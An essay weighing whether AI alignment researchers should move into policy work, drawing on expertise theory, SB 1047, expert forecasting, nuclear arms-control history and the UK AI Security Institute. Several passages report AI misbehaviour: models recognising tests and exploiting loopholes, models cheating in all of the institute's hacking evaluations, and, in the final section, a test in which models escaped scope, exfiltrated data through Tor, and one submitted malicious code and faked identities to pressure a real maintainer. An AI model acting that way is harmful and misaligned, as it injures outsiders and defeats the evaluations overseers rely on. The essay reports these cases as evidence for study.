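If Collins and Evans are right, an adviser who mainly questions engineers and explains their answers doesn't need to have trained a model. But this skill takes a long time to learn. Collins took his test after nearly a decade in the field, and he warns that a clear explanation makes people feel they understand a science when they still don't know what to ask next. A few weeks of reading should therefore be enough to repeat a briefing to a minister, but not to cross-examine an AI company. Most advisory jobs require something in between, and nearly all require less than Collins's test.

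A critic in Physics World thinks even this undervalues practical experience. The critic would rather have a paper on gravitational waves reviewed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who can talk like a specialist, because the physicist has handled data and instruments. Collins and Evans partly agree. They say the manager of a technical project needs "referred expertise", meaning experience of contributing to a related science. That supports putting a researcher in charge of judging safety tests, though not necessarily an alignment researcher.

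Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on questions outside their specialty. By their account, an alignment researcher who testifies about unemployment has no special standing. They also observe that scientists just outside a controversy tend to be more certain about it than the scientists involved, because those outside hear only simplified accounts.

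When two groups of experts need to combine what they know, only one has to learn the other's language. After radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England, government scientists ignored sheep farmers who knew how the sheep and the rainwater behaved there. The scientists needed to understand the farmers, who didn't have to become scientists themselves. In AI policy, either the official can learn machine learning or the researcher can learn how laws work. A researcher who moves into policy will have to keep talking to people who still do research, since Collins and Evans expect fluency in a field to fade without that contact.

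### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest example of science arbitration in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, chairs it. A team of more than 30 wrote the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists commented on early drafts, and then senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations reviewed a combined draft. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. The writers had the final say and made no policy recommendations.

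Their expertise mattered most where the evidence is easy to misread. For example, they warn that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, which a ministry without technical staff would struggle to work out from a company's results. But the writers also had to decide what to cover. They limited this edition to risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had included. This was sensible because a UN panel covers broader concerns, but their choice still supports American Scientist's point that values affect even the gathering of facts.

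Governments have used the report mainly as shared background for negotiations. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's findings were to inform discussions at India's AI summit. British and Indian ministers praised it in forewords, but neither named a decision it had changed.

Scientific advice on AI also dates quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A government that waits for the certainty an arbiter likes to offer may wait too long. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report in July and warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it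 may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Witnesses before legislatures

Scientists and executives who testify to legislatures mostly act as advocates. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should oversee AI, while Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules on particular uses of AI. Together they gave the senators a choice of policies, but no witness set out the range of options as a broker would. Little in their proposals depended on knowing how to train a model.

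That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He drew on tests his company had run with biosecurity experts, evidence that no generalist could have provided. The warning held up fairly well. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. But it didn't lead to a law. The subcommittee's leaders proposed a licensing body in September 2023, and Congress never created it.

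### Eminent scientists on both sides of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether models costing over $100 million to train could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards in place. Senator Scott Wiener's office named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited AI researchers, as supporters in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Bengio (2024) called the bill "technically sound". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that it would harm open-source developers, academic research and small companies. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it. The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* had 228 signatories, with Berkeley professors listed first.

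These people knew about as much machine learning as anyone alive, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain why they disagreed. Part of the dispute was about what the bill said. Li objected to its "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A developer can't shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded, so a strict requirement would have threatened the open release of models. Legislators needed to hear this technical point, but it takes only one sentence to explain. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that amendments limited key requirements to models that the developer controls. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus complained that Li's article didn't reflect this change. Someone who had never trained a network could have settled the matter by reading the amended bill carefully.

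Other parts of the dispute were about law and economics. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in Ng's newsletter, objected that developers might become liable for harm others did with their models. That is mainly a legal question, and economists are better able than computer scientists to estimate what the bill would have cost small companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made one mostly technical objection, that the bill's thresholds for cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and worried about holding back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Machine-learning researchers can help with the first objection, but the concern about innovation is mainly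 about what California should be willing to risk.

Newsom said he would work with Li and other experts on what to do next, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their working group reported in June 2025, and three months later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had criticized this kind of threshold, so his decision to sign suggests that the technical objection wasn't his main concern.

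The experts on both sides had interests at stake. Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill. On the other side, Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit's political arm co-sponsored the bill, was an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company. These ties don't show that anyone was insincere, but an official who couldn't assess the arguments would have had trouble deciding whom to trust.

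### How well experts predict

Advice on policy usually contains a forecast, and the best-known evidence on expert forecasts is discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave more than 80,000 probability estimates over nearly two decades. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared the estimates with what happened and with the results of simple forecasting methods.

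The experts' forecasts were little better than giving each answer a one-in-three chance, and worse than statistical rules that extended recent trends. The experts were about as accurate outside their specialties as inside them. Students who had read only short briefings did worse than the experts, so some knowledge helped, but additional knowledge soon added little. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything by one big idea, and those whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

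Tetlock's experts studied politics, and machine-learning researchers might be better at forecasting their own technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament with 80 experts on AI and other global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which did happen. On average, the experts had given it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

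A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 8.6% scores

(1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84,

while a forecast of 2.3% scores about 0.95, and someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were closer, but both groups were badly wrong. Over all the questions that had been resolved by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

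AI researchers' longer-range forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the group AI Impacts asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks but only by 2116 for occupations. An official who saw only the tasks forecast would have planned for a much earlier change than one who saw only the occupations forecast.

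These studies give little reason to trust a researcher over a well-read generalist on how voters, companies or foreign governments will react to a law. But policy judgment involves more than forecasting, and none of them tested whether experts recommend good laws. For their second edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasting research by the institute and the OECD, which seems wiser than relying on their own guesses.

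### The first famous supporter and the tenth

Some people who lobby for AI safety argue that the first world-famous scientist to support a policy transforms its prospects, the third helps, and the tenth is little more than a number in a survey. There is a statistical case for this. Suppose each scientist's judgment contains an error of variance 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because scientists read the same papers and talk to each other. The average of *n* judgments then has an error variance of

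0.5 + 0.5/*n*.

The variance is 1 for one scientist, 0.67 for three and 0.55 for ten. The second and third scientists together reduce it by 0.33, while the next seven reduce it by only 0.12. If scientists mostly repeat each other, the later ones reduce it even less.

Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) reports that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, sided with Li. Lovely notes that both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li's article. One eminent opponent was enough for politicians who wanted to show that they had expert support, although they may well have opposed the bill anyway. Hinton and Bengio already supported the bill, and a third supporter of their rank would probably have changed little. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a time when a small group of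 advisers had real influence, and argues that an individual scientist's voice now gets lost among many others.

An alignment researcher who isn't famous shouldn't change careers to lend their name to a policy, since they can sign a letter in five minutes from their current job. Good research could also win over a scientist who later becomes as influential as Yoshua Bengio, which is a reason to stay in research. This works best if the researcher finds out which questions a rising scientist is unsure about and studies those.

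Little-known researchers are most useful in policy work that brings little or no public credit. The International AI Safety Report was written mostly by people far less famous than its chair, and several of them work at policy institutes rather than in machine-learning departments. Someone also had to notice that a developer can't shut down a model that others have downloaded, and then draft an amendment to address the problem. A legislator's staff may ask an advocate why developers can't simply program in the goals they want, a question many professional lobbyists can't answer well. A researcher can, but so can anyone with enough interactional expertise, so the case for sending a researcher is strongest when the staff will ask questions nobody has prepared for.

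## Atomic scientists in arms control as a precedent

The closest precedent for alignment researchers who move into policy is the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then tried to control it. From 1945 they lobbied Congress, drafted a plan for the United Nations, advised presidents, and debated with Soviet colleagues how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. Besides expert knowledge, they had the prestige of having built the bomb, access to people in power, and an organization. An alignment researcher who changes careers can count on bringing only the knowledge, so it matters how much of the physicists' influence came from their knowledge.

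### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under military oversight. Scientists from the wartime laboratories objected. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) describes how they organized at each site and then formed a federation. Some thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby Congress and talk to the press. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reports that their protests flooded the House committee, which began overhauling the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and the version that President Truman signed in 1946 created a civilian commission to run atomic energy.

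The scientists' knowledge of physics didn't help them judge whether a general or a civilian should be in charge, but it was more relevant to the public's fear that a single "atomic secret" might slip out. They explained that the basic science was already public and that a country building a bomb mainly needed expertise, industry and money. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that these explanations had limited impact. Congress probably listened to the scientists because they had made the bomb and because so many of them complained at once. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that making the bomb had given them an aura of limitless capacity.

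The atomic scientists won only part of what they wanted. TIME reported that they disliked the bill's emphasis on secrecy, and the final law kept strict secrecy rules. Support for military control rose again in February 1946, when the press broke a story about Soviet spies, and the scientists had no effective reply.

The scientists were right about how soon other countries could build a bomb, but they still lost the argument. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviets to take much longer, partly because he doubted they could get good uranium ore. But the public trusted Groves most, since he presumably knew the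 most secrets, and his secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and others from arguing the point.

### Oppenheimer's plan and Baruch's

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants to design a system for international control of atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the other consultants how atomic energy works and then wrote most of their report.

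The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail, so they proposed a UN agency that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations under license. The agency would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

Zaidi and Dafoe think nobody could have drawn up this plan without a scientist, because most of the people working on it knew very little about atomic energy. Oppenheimer explained the facts and also suggested technical arrangements that would give the negotiators more options. The most important was "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel would still run a power station but wouldn't explode. Since isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a country couldn't easily separate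 them again. If this had worked, governments could safely have run their own reactors.

It didn't work, because a country with enough skill could remove the added isotope. The consultants admitted this in the report, and other scientists, as well as Groves, attacked the idea soon after publication. The same expert gave the plan its most attractive feature and its worst technical flaw, and his colleagues on the committee couldn't tell one from the other. This is an argument for sending a second specialist, because a committee of laypeople can learn from the first but can't check what they have learned.

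Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the US in the UN talks, then rewrote the plan. He removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the US gave up anything important. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all atomic bombs within three months and insisted on keeping its veto. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions effectively killed it.

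Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several reasons at once, including mistrust between the two powers and their conflicting interests around the world. Better physics wouldn't have saved it, though better political skill might at least have kept the original version alive for longer. By the spring of 1946, someone who knew how to handle a president would have helped the scientists more than another physicist. They were unprepared for Baruch's appointment, and Oppenheimer had made a poor impression on Truman in October 1945 by wringing his hands over the bomb. Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and, apart from his work on the report, kept him away from policy after that.

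### What taking sides cost

Oppenheimer later regained influence as a government adviser, but lost it for good in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance. Without it, he couldn't see the documents he was supposed to advise on. His advising career ended after he recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, a weapon up to a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

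Other scientists got into trouble. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and Churchill thought this brought Bohr close to "mortal crimes". In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. The FBI collected more than 1,500 pages on Albert Einstein.

Rubinson argues in *Containing science* that US officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons for moral reasons, and countered those who gave technical reasons by promoting pronuclear scientists with equally technical objections. This is a problem for the idea that expertise wins policy arguments, because a government can usually find an expert on the other side.

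The risk of losing access is a reason for an adviser to choose their fights, but not to avoid them all. Suppose an adviser produces 6 units of policy work a year and expects to serve for ten more years. If opposing a program carries a 20% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is

0.2 × 6 × 10 = 12 units.

If the adviser has a 5% chance of changing the decision, opposing the program is worthwhile only if a better decision is worth more than 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240 units. That equals 40 years of ordinary work, which seems a lot to expect from a better decision on a minor rule but not from one on the hydrogen bomb.

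### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Attempts to ban nuclear tests are better evidence on whether technical knowledge helps in arms control, because both governments asked scientists a factual question about whether anyone could detect a secret test.

Concern about fallout had made a test ban politically attractive. The physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the US was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling launched an appeal for a complete ban, and 2,000 American scientists signed the appeal within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

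That November, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* describes its members as skeptics who were as ready to explain what technology couldn't do as what it could. Wang's example is a nuclear-powered bomber, an impractical project that cost $1 billion. The committee also gave Eisenhower a second opinion on a test ban, which Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons, strongly opposed.

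In early 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, plus mobile inspection teams, could detect underground nuclear explosions as small as one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the panel had data from only one such explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada called Rainier. The panel also ignored the possibility of deliberate concealment. It judged that a test ban would have large political advantages, although it included no diplomats or political scientists.

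Experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July. They soon agreed on how to detect nuclear tests in the air and under water, but underground tests were harder because an explosion produces waves much like an earthquake's. The only accepted way to tell them apart was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. This first movement has to be strong enough to stand out from background noise, so detecting smaller explosions takes more stations.

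| Proposal | Size of the network | What it was meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 posts, with existing earthquake stations for underground tests | Adequate monitoring, with no firm threshold |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 posts on land, and ten ships | Identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

The experts recommended a network based on the British proposal. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the network couldn't identify. The Soviet side estimated 20 such events a year, and the American side 100. The conference left open the political question of who would decide on each visit. The Soviet Union wanted a veto.

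### New data and the big hole

The agreement lasted about four months. Data from more US underground tests in October 1958 suggested that explosions made weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a test of a given size. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the recommended network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number was about zero.

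Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in November 1959 to discuss the data. They couldn't even agree on how strong a wave an explosion makes. If *Y* is the explosion's size in kilotons and *M* is the magnitude of the resulting waves, the two sides fitted these lines:

- Americans: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviets: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 1-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is 0, so the estimates differ by 0.55. This matters because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude. A difference of 0.55 therefore multiplies the number of earthquakes that could hide a test by

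10^0.55 ≈ 3.5.

The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets first estimated 7,400, and later 3,000.

Both sides had scientific arguments. The Soviets left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away because the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves at those distances. The Americans replied that leaving out inconvenient readings was bad statistics. Later measurements at the Nevada site gave a magnitude of about 3.92 for a 1-kiloton test, which is almost exactly halfway between the two estimates if the scales are comparable.

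Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* found that every scientist at the meeting took their own country's side on these questions, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. Barth found no evidence that the Americans were told to dispute the Soviet findings or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support either government's position.

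The other American argument was that a test could be deliberately concealed. At Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would push the surrounding rock so gently that the rock would spring back. This could make the signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could look like a 1-kiloton one.

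Bethe wanted a test ban, but he presented this theory in Geneva alongside Albert Latter, who had helped develop it and opposed a ban. This is probably the best example in this history of what an expert can add. Bethe could tell that an argument against his own side was sound, and his support made it harder to dismiss as propaganda. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice.

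They had a point. In March 1959 a panel of American experts had already concluded that concealment would probably weaken the signal only about tenfold. In 1962 the US began planning a cavity for a tiny 100-ton nuclear test, at a planned cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. The theory was correct, but it had made cheating look much easier than it was.

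### The treaty that left out underground tests

Research kept improving the estimates. By August 1962, American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. That winter President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3.

Suppose inspectors choose events at random and always recognize a test. With three inspections a year, they would catch a single secret test with a probability of between 3/15 = 20% and 3/10 = 30%. If the Soviets needed five secret tests to develop a weapon, inspectors would catch at least one with a probability of at least

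1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With ten inspections a year, the figure rises above 99%. Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious events, but they had no special ability to judge whether a two-thirds chance of getting caught would deter the Soviet government, or whether the Senate would accept the remaining risk.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted an agreement, and in 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, whose detection the experts had argued about most. Richards and Zavales think doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, but they doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if the two leaders had agreed on inspections. Kennedy had to promise the military chiefs an extensive program of underground testing to win their support for the partial treaty.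 Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US had wanted in 1963. The dispute had led the government to raise its funding of basic seismology from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million its advisers recommended, and to set up a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Scientists who went back to their laboratories thus removed the technical objection to a complete ban, but a few years too late for Kennedy to use the result.

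A compromise that the two sides discussed in 1960 shows what can go wrong when negotiators agree on a number too early. It would have banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought meant about 20 kilotons. In Nevada it turned out to mean about 10. The rock at the main Soviet site carries waves better, and later measurements there gave *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so the limit would have been

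log *Y* = (4.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 0.4, which means *Y* ≈ 2.5 kilotons.

The same rule would have allowed American tests four times as large as Soviet ones, and neither government knew it. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness, because the same number of operations can produce models of very different ability.

### Pugwash

Physicists also talked to their Soviet colleagues outside formal negotiations. The best-known meetings were the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in Britain in the 1950s. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. But *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes American participants who kept in close touch with the White House so that foreign colleagues would take them seriously, and a Chinese delegation under its government's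 political control.

At the tenth conference, in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring tests with sealed automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes". Within months the Soviet government had adopted the idea and proposed three sites. The talks failed anyway, because the Soviets wanted the boxes to replace inspections and the Americans didn't. Even so, the six scientists had produced a workable technical proposal faster than the diplomats had.

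Their most lasting influence was probably on missile defense. Many Soviet participants thought that shooting down missiles was obviously good. The Americans argued that if one side could block a counterattack, the other would no longer feel safe, so both should limit their defenses. The two governments agreed to do so in 1972. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits a community of American experts with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. But the argument about missile defense is more strategy than physics. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science also describes arms control as the joint creation of physicists and social scientists, so this history is a precedent for mixed teams rather than for physicists as such.

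The influence of Pugwash and similar groups is still disputed. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista credits them with important influence on Soviet policy, while many observers think their effect was negligible. Rubinson describes the scientists' long struggle with the US government as one of "consistent defeat". Some of this disagreement comes from different standards of success. Rubinson looks mainly at scientists who wanted nuclear disarmament, which they didn't get, whereas Evangelista and Adler count limits on testing and missile defense as successes.

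How much advocates can achieve also depends on how a government is structured. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after 1989 disarmament advocates could promote their ideas more easily in Moscow but had more trouble getting them carried out. In the old Soviet system, they had to win over a few people at the top, who could then impose a decision. An AI company run by a handful of executives may be more like that system than like the US Congress, so a researcher those executives trust could have a lot of influence without leaving the company.

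### Knowledge, prestige, access and organizing

The physicists' record looks different depending on which of their advantages was at work.

| Advantage | Clearest success | Clearest failure | Would an alignment researcher have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Designing the 1946 plan for international control | The 1959 dispute, in which each side's experts supported its government | Yes, on questions about AI models |
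| Prestige | Getting a hearing in Congress in 1945 | Oppenheimer lost his clearance despite his fame | Only a few |
| Access | The science committee's advice to Eisenhower | Truman shut Oppenheimer out | Rarely at first, except inside an AI company |
| Organizing | The campaign against the May-Johnson bill | No effective response to Baruch's appointment | No more than a generalist |

The atomic scientists' technical knowledge had the most influence when officials couldn't define a problem without help, and the least when each government had its own experts and already knew what it wanted. The campaign that most clearly changed a law depended mainly on the scientists' prestige and organizing.

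Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that experts may contribute more by shaping political discussions than by doing a little more science. The historical record supports this for some experts at some moments, but it doesn't show that they had to change careers. Most members of Eisenhower's committee kept their university posts, and Bethe went on doing physics for decades. Their advice was valuable partly because they were still doing research. For an alignment researcher, the closest equivalent is a part-time advisory role or a leave of absence, not a permanent move.

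### How far the comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) shows how often AI governance researchers turn to this history, usually for cautionary lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The scientists' position was also unusual in four ways.

The atomic scientists had standing because they had built a weapon that everyone knew had destroyed two cities. Most alignment researchers didn't create the AI systems they worry about, and the worst dangers they describe haven't happened. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have similar standing to the physicists, but their support didn't prevent the veto of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Less prominent alignment researchers should expect to be treated like any other expert.

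Governments owned nuclear weapons technology, so if a physicist convinced the president, the president could order a change in the bomb program. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so convincing a president is only a first step, and the companies will continue development in the meantime. On the other hand, governments in 1945 already employed many of the best nuclear physicists, while most of today's leading AI researchers work for the companies that a government would want to regulate. This makes an independent expert in a ministry more valuable now than another physicist was then. Researchers can also study many AI models without a security clearance, so they can still contribute after falling out with officials, although an AI company can cut off their access to its unreleased models.

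Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground. Nuclear energy also depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes. Inspectors might similarly be able to monitor the chips and electricity used in large AI training runs, but neither shows what the finished model can do, and anyone who has a copy can run it elsewhere. Evaluations are the closest equivalent to a seismograph for detecting a model's capabilities, but a model may recognize the test and behave differently.

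The seismologists also had the roughly ten years they needed to make monitoring good enough, and the rock under Nevada stayed the same while they worked. AI evaluators have to test new models every few months, and methods that worked on one model may fail on the next. A panel of eminent scientists that meets for a summer can't keep up, so a government that wants to check AI companies' claims needs researchers on its permanent staff.

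## Technical staff in government AI institutes

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each hired machine-learning researchers to check what AI companies say about their models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. The US Commerce Department founded an institute with the same name that year and has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened in 2024. All three sought similar researchers but have given them very different opportunities to be useful.

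### How AISI hired its researchers

In the four months to February 2024, AISI recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. By May, it had more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco. It now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

AISI attracts senior researchers despite paying them far less than a leading AI company would. It has advertised research salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. It also offers a lot of computing power, an organization that runs more like a startup than a ministry, and early access to the AI companies' best models, which few employers outside those companies can match. Senior recruits probably helped to attract others. Geoffrey Irving had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined, and he notes in *Why I joined AISI*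 that the people who asked him about the move were often considering a similar one.

AISI's budget also helps. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, so AISI has roughly $80 million. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a hundred would cost AISI $30 million, leaving $50 million for computing, security and grants. CAISSI could hire 33 researchers with its whole budget, leaving almost nothing for computing.

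AISI's staff released Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models, in April 2024. Later that year, they and their American counterparts tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they found that leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. They also showed that letting an AI agent use more computing power during a test changes how capable it appears.

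A long list of publications shows that the staff are busy and competent, but not that they changed any government decisions. It also shows that a researcher who joins AISI may hardly be leaving alignment. AISI does its own alignment research, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects from a £27 million fund.

### Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung

Irving accepted a job as AISI's research director in December 2023, started the following April, and became its chief scientist. Jade Leung became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and later also advised the prime minister on AI. Despite her technical title, she trained mainly in governance rather than machine learning. She studied engineering, then wrote an Oxford doctorate on how governments and companies come to control new technologies, helped build the Centre for the Governance of AI, and worked on governance at OpenAI.

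Irving's background probably shows most in AISI's alignment work, since a government testing body could easily have only measured what models can do. Someone had to decide which theoretical research was worth public money, and very few civil servants could have judged the proposals. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving credits the institute as a whole with sharpening the conversation about AI risk in the British government, among its partners and in public.

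Leung's contribution was broader. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she played a leading role in setting up the institute and helped build its research capability. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also credits her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK. Experience of training models would have helped little with either. Ministers tend to praise people who step down, so this is weak evidence of how well she did these things, but it does show what the job involved.

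Leung's career counts against the idea that only a machine-learning researcher can run a technical organization. She had worked alongside researchers for years, which is how people acquire what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and she had colleagues like Irving to judge the research itself. It is impossible to say whether either would have done as well without the other, because they worked at AISI at the same time.

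Leung and Irving both gave up their full-time roles in 2026 for family or personal reasons. Leung became AISI's vice-chair and kept an advisory role in government. Irving co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence, and several members of AISI's alignment team joined him. A famous researcher can help a government recruit a team quickly, but some of the team may follow when the researcher leaves.

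### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most revealing research began with its own mistake in a July 2026 test of how well seven models could hack into a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, models also acted against real people and organizations on the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

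The researchers had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and nobody had built a live monitor for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible unless the model went beyond its intended scope. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider these risks as models improved. Only a week earlier, its staff had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI's security team discovered the problem when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. A large team of excellent researchers had missed a fairly ordinary security risk, and security staff and a careful programmer limited the damage.

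Explaining the attack took research skill. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, telling the model which people are real would be a simple remedy.

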